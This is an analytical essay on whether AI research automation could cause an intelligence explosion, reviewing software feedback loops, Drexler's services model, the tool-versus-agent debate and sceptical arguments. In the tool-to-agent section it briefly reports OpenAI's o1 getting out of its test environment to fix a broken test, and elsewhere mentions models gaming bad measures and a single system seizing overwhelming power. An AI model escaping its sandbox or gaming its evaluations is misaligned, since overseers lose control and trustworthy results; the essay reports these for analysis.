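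The answer about money has held up well, but the answer about experiments is weaker than it seems. A shortage of scientists shows that some extra scientists would help, but a thousand times as many might still have to wait for the same equipment. The appeal to faster hardware has two other weaknesses. Without better software, it would produce a speed explosion, not an intelligence explosion. The thousandfold gain also assumes that the first AGI runs at about the speed of a brain, whereas today's models already run on electronic chips.

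### The software loop

Recent versions of the argument reverse that fallback by holding hardware fixed and considering how far AI could improve through better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from AI that can do every AI research task a person could do remotely. Chan and colleagues made a similar argument in September 2026. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, pointed out how senior some of the signatories were, including Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. They call an explosion possible but not certain. They know the work firsthand, and some of them have a commercial interest in it.

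As AI gets better and faster at research, it adds to the research workforce, and the larger workforce then produces better AI. Chan and colleagues think this loop may differ from the older one between chips and chip-design tools, because AI replaces people in a growing share of the work and each improvement therefore speeds up more of the process than the last.

Forethought uses a toy model to show that such a loop could either fizzle out or explode. The model starts with a stock of chips that runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips run two researchers. Good ideas then get harder to find, and the next doubling takes more papers. In the table, progress fizzles out when the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, and explodes when it rises by half.

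| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months (fizzle) | Papers needed (explosion) | Months (explosion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Progress speeds up if each doubling of software performance takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and fizzles if it takes more. The same threshold applied to the work of Yudkowsky's accelerating designers. Even a fizzle could be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35% longer, software would become about thirty times better in ten months. Forethought compares this very roughly with a year of AI progress today, when growing compute also contributes.

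In the toy model, the number of researchers grows but their ability doesn't, so it describes what Ord calls a labour explosion rather than the intelligence explosion Good described. Forethought links the two by arguing that companies can often turn efficiency into ability. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, a company can train the same model with half the compute or a more capable one with the same compute, and companies usually prefer the more capable one. Chan and colleagues add that a huge number of mediocre researchers might be no substitute for one genius, in which case counting researchers would understate the value of cleverer AI.

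### How large the workforce could be

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. The calculation uses tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

1. OpenAI alone has enough compute for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day.
2. In a test of AI research tasks, models generated about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The estimate treats this as one researcher's working day.
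3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers.
4. A researcher-day might take ten times more or fewer tokens, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers, so even the low end would be an enormous increase. Forethought also estimates millions, but uses a different argument. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a company that has finished training can run a very large number of copies on the same chips.

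The weakest assumption is that AI as good as a top researcher will need no more computing power to run than today's models. The test in the second step shows how much text models produce in a working day, but not how much they would need to produce to match an expert. Models often do better when they think for longer, and Forethought warns that the first fully capable AI researchers might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. At 2,000 seconds, the estimate falls from 20 million researchers to 10,000, about the size of the workforce that companies already have. Another assumption is that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

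High running costs would probably delay the large workforce rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a 2,000-fold cost disadvantage would disappear in about one to three and a half years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer to close the gap.

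Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because many would duplicate one another's work and some problems have to wait for the answers to others. Forethought estimates that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and roughly guesses that it might double every month or two once AI did all the research, which is three to six times as fast. Any speedup beyond that depends on whether the loop keeps accelerating.

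### Why software could move first

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the possible loops into three: software, chip technology and chip production. The last two are hardware loops and are delayed by manufacturing, since even a better chip design helps only as the new chips arrive. A software improvement can spread at once to every suitable chip a company already owns.

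AI research may also be easier to automate than most work. Chan and colleagues point out that nearly all of it happens on computers and that success is often easy to measure. AI companies also have detailed records of how their staff do it, and a strong commercial reason to automate it.

Chan and colleagues list four sources of friction that can still limit the software loop: ideas get harder to find, compute and data run short, AI cannot yet do some tasks, and some steps take a fixed time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. But nobody expects the supply of chips to stay fixed. Forethought holds it fixed to isolate the effect of software, and thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely if hardware also improves.

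### What AI researchers thought between 2016 and 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports three surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents read a short version of the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Other questions were about what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

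| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after high-level machine intelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |

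The typical respondent therefore thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong, but did not expect a sudden jump. Between 210 and 390 people answered each question each year. In 2023, only 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, the respondents expected it to take 19 years for AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has already produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. Since the respondents underestimated AI's progress at research by that much, they may also have been wrong about its consequences.

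In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort would have had one of the smallest effects. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, think progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. Both could be right, since losing half of a workforce is very different from losing nine-tenths of it. But if the respondents were right, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would help less than their number suggests. An unusual number of respondents answered 0% or 100%, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

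## The case that widespread narrow tools lead to general AI

Good, Chalmers and Forethought all begin with a system that can do an AI researcher's whole job. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that rapid AI progress doesn't require such a system. AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, and a different program could do each. He thinks an industry full of these programs could improve AI as fast as Good's machine, even if none of them could rewrite itself or do every job.

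People who say that narrow AI makes AGI inevitable are making two claims. The first is that many narrow tools can speed up AI research, and the second is that the spread of these tools will lead to AGI. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

### An industry that improves itself

Drexler describes AI in terms of services, such as translating a page or laying out a chip, with complex services using simpler ones. Developing a new AI service involves interpreting the customer's request, proposing a design, testing the result and upgrading it after use. If AI also does this work, then developing new services becomes a service itself, and the industry can meet requests that no existing product covers. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services".

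Drexler's argument for rapid progress is that if AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can also take over the parts of AI research that people still do, since those are human tasks too. This addresses the limit in the chip-design example, where people kept a tenth of the work and so the cycle could never run more than ten times faster. In his picture that tenth keeps shrinking, because the industry also works on automating what remains. He gave no date for this. In 2019, programs could already search for better network designs, but people had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected human insight to remain necessary for some time.

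The first premise, that AI can take over all human tasks, already assumes AGI in some form, so the argument can't show that narrow tools will lead to AGI. It does show that research can speed up long before AGI exists, since every job that AI takes over makes the remaining research faster.

Drexler also has a practical reason to prefer an industry to a self-improving machine. A company that makes self-driving cars can pool data from the millions of miles its fleet drives each day, train a better driving system centrally, test it and send it to every car. A car that rewrote its own software would learn only from its own trips, and nobody would have tested the result.

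### One trip round the loop

Suppose that separate companies sell the tools for each stage of AI development. A single round of improvement might go like this:

1. **Code writing.** A coding tool produces a faster version of the program that trains models. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, point to AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better programs. It found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that neural networks perform most.
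2. **Chip layout.** A layout tool rearranges circuits to save space or power. AlphaEvolve has improved circuits in production chips too. New chips take years to arrive, so this step helps later rounds.
3. **Data generation.** A model spends extra computing time on hard problems, a checker keeps the good answers, and the next model trains on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess and Go by a similar method. The checking matters, because models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse.
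4. **Experiment running.** Another tool tries hundreds of combinations of the new code, data and settings on small models, and drops the poor ones early.
5. **Evaluation.** A testing service measures the survivors and looks for failures. The winner goes into the next products, including the coding tool that starts the next round.

The gains compound even though each tool works on something other than itself. Genewein and colleagues think weak versions of such loops are arguably running already, and none of the five steps requires AGI.

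They consider evaluation one of the most likely places for the loop to stall, because nobody yet knows how to scale reliable feedback as fast as the systems being evaluated. Evaluation would then limit the speed of every round, but rushing it could be worse than waiting. A faulty coding tool that passed its tests would introduce its faults into every company's next round, and in a dispersed industry no one would be in charge of finding them.

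### The pull from advice to action

Some writers doubt that AI tools would remain tools rather than become agents. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky introduced this distinction in 2011. Both tools and agents work out which action would best serve some purpose. A tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent takes the action. A tool in this sense can be very general, and Karnofsky thought it should be our default picture of AGI.

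*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that tools will lose to agents in the market. People who ask for directions want to reach a destination, and the directions are only a means to that. As AI gets faster, the person who approves each step also becomes the main source of delay. If human approval takes half the time of each trading decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. In "advanced chess", where people compete with a program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

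Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and when to stop. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial does. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever action is useless, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool. This argument is less convincing, because enough data may be expensive to collect, and language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text. But the newer method of training models on their own successful attempts at problems fits the argument well.

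*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on markets. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses all of their resources, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner can still refuse, but would be strongly tempted to agree if the plan is good. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI may start to take initiative without being asked, because training it to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

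I find little to dispute here as far as autonomy goes, but autonomy isn't generality.

A trading program can act without human approval and still be unable to do anything except trade. If every narrow tool became an agent, the world would have millions of narrow agents. For AGI to follow, something would also have to make them broader.

### Whether narrow skills add up

General models have already replaced many single-task systems. In 2019, Drexler wrote that the networks for recognising faces, translating and playing Go were separate, and that it would be surprising if one design were best for all of them. A single general model can now do many such tasks, even if a specialist still beats it at Go.

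One of Drexler's own examples helps explain the change. He notes that a translation system would work better with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. But a company that has paid to train a model with all that knowledge can offer a second service at little extra cost. Drexler expected systems to stay narrow instead, because developers who care about efficiency will remove whatever translation doesn't need. Companies now often train a large general model and then derive smaller, cheaper ones from it for particular jobs. In those cases the general system comes before the narrow tools, which is the reverse of what the inevitability claim predicts.

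General ability might instead belong to a network of agents, which *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls "patchwork AGI". To write a financial report, for example, one agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a coordinator assembles the result, though none of them could do the whole job alone. With enough agents and good ways for them to find and hire one another, the network might be able to do everything people can. AGI would then be a property of the economy as a whole, and it would be hard to say when it had arrived.

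In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas call the picture of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence were social: primates lived in larger groups, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing and bureaucracy coordinated people over generations. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy his accounts helped run. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city" as people and AI agents form similar societies, in which agents copy themselves, divide up a problem and recombine the results.

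That may well describe how advanced AI will be organised, but it is weak support for the claim that narrow tools add up to AGI. The scribe had a general mind, as does everyone else in a city, so human societies give us little evidence of what route planners and translation programs could do together.

The experiment behind the article has the same limitation, because each "society" it studied was inside one general model. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with that of ordinary models on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models produced far more questions and answers, changes of viewpoint and reconciliations of conflicting views, even in reasoning of similar length. The researchers then amplified an internal feature associated with surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!",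 in a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing the feature lowered it to 23.8%. This is good evidence that a debate-like style helps with that puzzle.

Real teams of agents have a mixed record. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with the same tools and computing budget for single agents and teams. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others tended to make results worse. If that pattern holds, better models will reduce the need for a patchwork of agents, though teams given a larger computing budget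 may do better.

Even these teams consisted of general models. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's agent groups is often superficial, with one general model playing several roles under different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. They think this could change. For now, the popularity of agent teams is mostly evidence that general models are useful in groups, and very little evidence of what narrow systems could do together.

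### Reasons the tools might stay tools

Drexler rejects two arguments that AGI is unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI might turn into AGI. He replies that improvement can happen across an industry without any self-improving agent. The second is that AGI might be too valuable to resist. He replies that a suitable set of services could provide whatever a customer might want from a general agent.

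He argues against a particular kind of AGI, a single agent that transforms itself and pursues its own goals in the world. A complete set of services would count as AGI by the usual definition, and he calls such services a form of general intelligence in his report's subtitle. He also concedes that AGI agents will probably follow "unless actively prevented", because many people want to build them and services that can develop any AI system could develop AGI agents too. He adds that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

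This concession contains the best argument that narrow tools lead to AGI. Someone can use the tools to build a general mind, even if the tools never merge into one. But the argument depends on services that are already close to comprehensive. An economy with excellent translation programs and chip-layout tools could still be far from having them.

Cost is one reason many tools stay narrow. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the most advanced models are too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Software that reads number plates in a car park, for example, doesn't need to answer chemistry questions. Falling prices weaken this argument but don't remove it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost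 about $250,000 in six years. But if a general model charged one cent per image and a specialist model a tenth of a cent, a business with a billion images would still save $9 million by using the specialist. Such savings keep narrow tools in use, but they don't stop anyone from building AGI for customers who want a more capable system.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people should build AI tools but deliberately stop short of AGI. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. A tool lacks at least one of these. It might be highly intelligent but narrow, or general but dependent on constant supervision, and people could combine several tools while still overseeing the whole. He thinks such tools could transform medicine, science and education, so society could forgo AGI, enforce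 that choice with legal limits, and still get most of what it wants from AI.

Aguirre's definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one. A system that could do any intellectual work but acted only with a person's approval would be AGI in the usual sense but a tool in his. That makes his stopping point easier to reach but harder to maintain, because Gwern expects the market to add autonomy. Aguirre also expects this pressure. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same essay, he imagines a chief executive whose rivals use AI advisers. The advice keeps proving good, until the executive's job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, which leaves open whether rules could withstand competition between firms and states.

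### What would settle the question

Narrow tools can speed up AI research without producing AGI, as the five-step loop shows. AGI could also arrive before the tools spread widely. Businesses took a long time to reorganise around electricity and computers, and Tomašev and colleagues expect similar delays with AI agents. Those delays would slow a patchwork AGI, which needs a dense network of users and suppliers, much more than they would slow a company training a general system in its own data centre.

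We therefore can't tell from faster research or the number of tools in use whether narrow tools are adding up to AGI. A better test would be to give a network of single-task systems jobs in fields where nobody had built a tool, and record how much human work each new service required. If that work fell towards zero as the network grew, with no general model inside it, narrow tools would be adding up to general ability. If it fell only when someone inserted a more capable general model, the network's breadth would be coming from separate work on general models.

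The test has to cover the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone. Tests of individual agents would miss this because, in the model in *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), better communication alone can make a group start to coordinate without any change in its members.

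*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a related prediction about causal reasoning. On one test, leading models score at least 96% on questions about what was observed, but only 20–75% on questions about what would have happened otherwise. The paper predicts that larger size or more reasoning training alone will not bring any model's gap within 10 points, whereas adding an outside system for checking and memory to an unchanged model should close most of it. A model that closed the gap without such a system would refute the claim. If the outside system worked, that would show that coordination matters, though the system would still be coordinating a general model.

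So far, developers have pursued general AI separately from narrow tools. Aguirre notes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all set out to build AGI from the start, and their general models did not come from accumulating chess programs and route planners. That could change once AI can develop new services with little human help, because building a general system would then take far less effort and many more people could attempt it.

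## The case that progress will stay gradual

People who doubt that AI progress will be explosive make three different claims: that progress will not accelerate, that it will accelerate only modestly or briefly, and that society will feel the effects slowly however fast the laboratories move. If AI research ran at twice its old pace for three years and then slowed down again, while hospitals and law firms took fifteen years to make use of the results, the first claim would be false and the other two would be true. The claims are easy to confuse, but evidence against one may not weaken the others.

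### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad (2024) makes the most careful philosophical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he rejects the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Ordinary fast growth would not be enough. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years. In the model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has risen a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

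Thorstad uses world population as a cautionary example. A 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, taking the total from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

He gives five reasons to expect something similar of AI. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, ideas get harder to find, and a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. Chips also face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

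Thorstad finds that in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, as in chess, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Princeton CITP models a feedback loop with returns this poor, in which intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. In this model, a machine that has climbed from level 2 to level 2,000 improves only eleven times as fast as it did at the start. Its intelligence after time T grows roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

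Whether progress looks gradual depends heavily on the choice of scale, as the Elo ratings showed. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had. The length of the tasks AI can complete is now a reasonable candidate, although it is not the same thing as intelligence. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that, for AI research, this length has risen more than a thousandfold since 2023, though companies also spent far more on compute over those years.

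### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers defends his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this comparison covers only the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries, Thorstad says, were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves. These are good objections, and they show that the example gives the thesis very little support.

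Thorstad's reply to Bostrom is less successful. Bostrom calculates the rate at which intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into AI by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If machines supply effort in proportion to their intelligence I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then I grows at a rate proportional to I², which is singular growth. Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, assuming that a roughly constant effort had kept computing capacity doubling. Thorstad points out that the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

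But with a doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-million-fold over that period, so the effort needed for each added unit of capacity still fell more than 100,000-fold. With those figures, growth in Bostrom's equation is proportional to about I^1.8 instead of I², and intelligence still reaches infinity in a finite time. Thorstad's objection works only if he is also right that chip capacity is a poor guide to intelligence. If intelligence rose linearly while effort rose eighteenfold, each unit of intelligence became harder to gain, and Bostrom's model produces no explosion.

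Bostrom made other suggestions, such as training an AI on the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad considers several of them plausible ways to improve a system but sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it "has only taken us so far".

### An explosion that stops early

Thorstad's arguments are about growth through many orders of magnitude. He accepts that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to progress "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". His case is therefore compatible with an acceleration that lasts a few years.

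Ord explains that a model with a singularity may describe reality for only a short time before some limit takes over, but AI's capability could still grow enormously in that time if the plateau is high enough. A practical limit, such as a shortage of electricity, could stop AI from improving far below the highest intelligence that physics allows, yet still far above human intelligence.

Even a mild acceleration would change the balance between competitors. If a company is six months ahead of its rival and both start moving twice as fast, a six-month lead amounts to a year of progress at the old pace. Ord worries that a much larger speed-up would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

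In the best-known argument that AI will destroy humanity, one system gains overwhelming power before anyone can respond. Thorstad finds slower growth reassuring because he thinks it would give competitors and governments time to respond. That is true of growth spread over decades. But a burst of growth that ended after two years would give governments little time, and it would still be consistent with his scepticism about sustained growth.

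### Whether progress has already accelerated

Some sceptics have denied that AI progress is accelerating at all. El Louadi (November 2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that AI progress showed no inflection point. He noted that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

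A more basic problem with his chart of smooth progress is that he calculated its line from the growth in training compute, using a formula in which performance improves smoothly with compute. The line would have looked smooth regardless of how AI research was progressing.

The futurist Ramez Naam also saw no acceleration when he wrote *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026. Two months later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did report an acceleration in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff, who had worked inside the company for eleven weeks, judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

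The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, all these figures are above 1, so progress has probably accelerated.

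El Louadi's description of current models as narrow has not held up either, at least in the usual sense of a system like Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still calls GPT-6 narrow in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), but he is complaining about uneven ability, since the reason he gives in passing is that it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos.

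El Louadi is still right about one important point, that no AI system yet improves itself without people. In September 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart of its own research was still at 0%. OpenAI said the same month that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today".

### Whether the loop is strong enough

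METR's findings weaken Naam's remark about acceleration more than they weaken his main argument. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect the improvement to become self-sustaining.

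AI can help improve AI without making progress self-sustaining, just as a nuclear reaction dies out when each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average. If the feedback loop has only a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, a 10% improvement in AI leads to further gains of about 2.5% in total. Progress then stops unless people keep adding improvements of their own.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the evidence behind Naam's view. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process. Each increase in AI's ability should then speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam adds that research may need better AI just to maintain its current rate of progress. If research problems became 30% harder each year and AI made researchers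 30% more productive, progress would be no faster than before, even though everyone would notice how useful AI was.

Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report to mean that no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns are in sight that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because of the redactions.

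Naam intends his estimate to apply even to a loop that runs without people, but his data come from a period when people still did much of the research. The loop might behave differently once AI did all of it. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that we need better data. His calculation is a good reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could begin after full automation.

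Narayanan cites a precedent from software engineering. In 2025, many people expected output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and by his account they release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects AI research to go the same way, with companies handing AI every task they can specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-specify work in between. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also accepts that self-improvement is real and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but no fast takeoff. Both predict a modest acceleration, which is what METR found, so its report can't show that they are wrong.

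### What the "self" in self-improvement is

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that what is improving when AI "improves itself" depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. A model may write the training code, but something still has to decide which tasks are worth doing, what data to use and what counts as success, and if people decide these things, they are part of the "self".

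Companies can automate some of this judgement where a computer can check the answers, and Salvaggio thinks this explains much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. He doesn't think this progress shows that the models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He has the same reservation about METR's estimate, because it relies heavily on benchmarks and therefore on the kinds of problem that fit on a test.

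He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound collapses into a howl. Today's agents are mostly copies with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas when they work on their own output.

His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' authors then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and kept following approaches that had obviously failed. The experiment is more informative than another coding benchmark because it tests judgement, which coding benchmarks leave out. But it tested models from mid-2026, and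 these weaknesses might soon disappear. Narayanan, whose own group found similar ones, chooses not to rely on them for that reason.

Patel replies that AI research has plenty of checkable measures of its own, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also thinks that gains in AI research spread widely. Engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating images.

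Data is a harder case for Patel, since people choose it. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pretraining, the main phase of training. Most of the improvement in data came from new ways to filter text and generate it artificially. Machine learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects that AI systems doing research could do it too.

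This answers part of Salvaggio's objection. Unseen text and open problems come from outside the model, so a loop that uses them does not have to degrade into repeating the model's own output. But researchers can use them only to check whether an idea worked, not to decide which expensive experiment to try next or when to give up on one, which is where the agents failed. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, adds that defining a good measure is most of the work, because models learn to game a bad one.

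Even if Salvaggio is right, progress could accelerate a great deal. As in the chip-design example, the limit depends on how much of the work people still do. If choosing goals and data were a twentieth of the work, research could become almost twenty times faster. His argument counts much more against a fully automated loop than against a fast one that still needs people at a few important points.

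### Why the effects could be slow anyway

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor care less about how fast AI improves than about what happens afterwards. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the thesis of a widely read essay from earlier that year, that AI helps or harms people when they use it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that many steps lie between development and use. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

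*AI as Normal Technology*, a talk Narayanan gave for the World Bank, distinguishes methods, applications and adoption, using software as an example. A language model is a method, and a code editor built around it is an application. Adoption starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and goes much further if software eventually adapts to each user. Each stage has its own speed limit. New methods can reach products in days, but workers have to learn new habits, firms have to reorganise and legislators may have to change the law. Adoption is usually the slowest stage, so it determines how quickly the effects appear.

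Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. Better technology is already available, so inventing more would not fix the problem. In medicine, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

Their favourite statistic is about "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Nearly a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Even among paying customers, the figure was below 7%, according to O'Reilly. But use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically. This partly undermines their point, because a better product removed a barrier to adoption almost at once, though it could not have done the same for a legal barrier.

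Narayanan and Kapoor say their view does not depend on AI improving slowly. After the disappointing launch of GPT-5 made some readers more sympathetic to the view, they told those readers that they had misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day should not put anyone off either. The AI results of 2026 therefore don't refute them, and economic figures are a better test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI as Normal Technology* that by May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson had found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked easy to automate, such as radiology. So far, the claim that AI will affect the economy slowly has held up well.

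Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out one of the exceptions to the case for gradual progress. Criminals who use AI to attack computers don't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator, so harm from misuse can arrive much sooner than the economic benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan think society should prepare by strengthening its defences.

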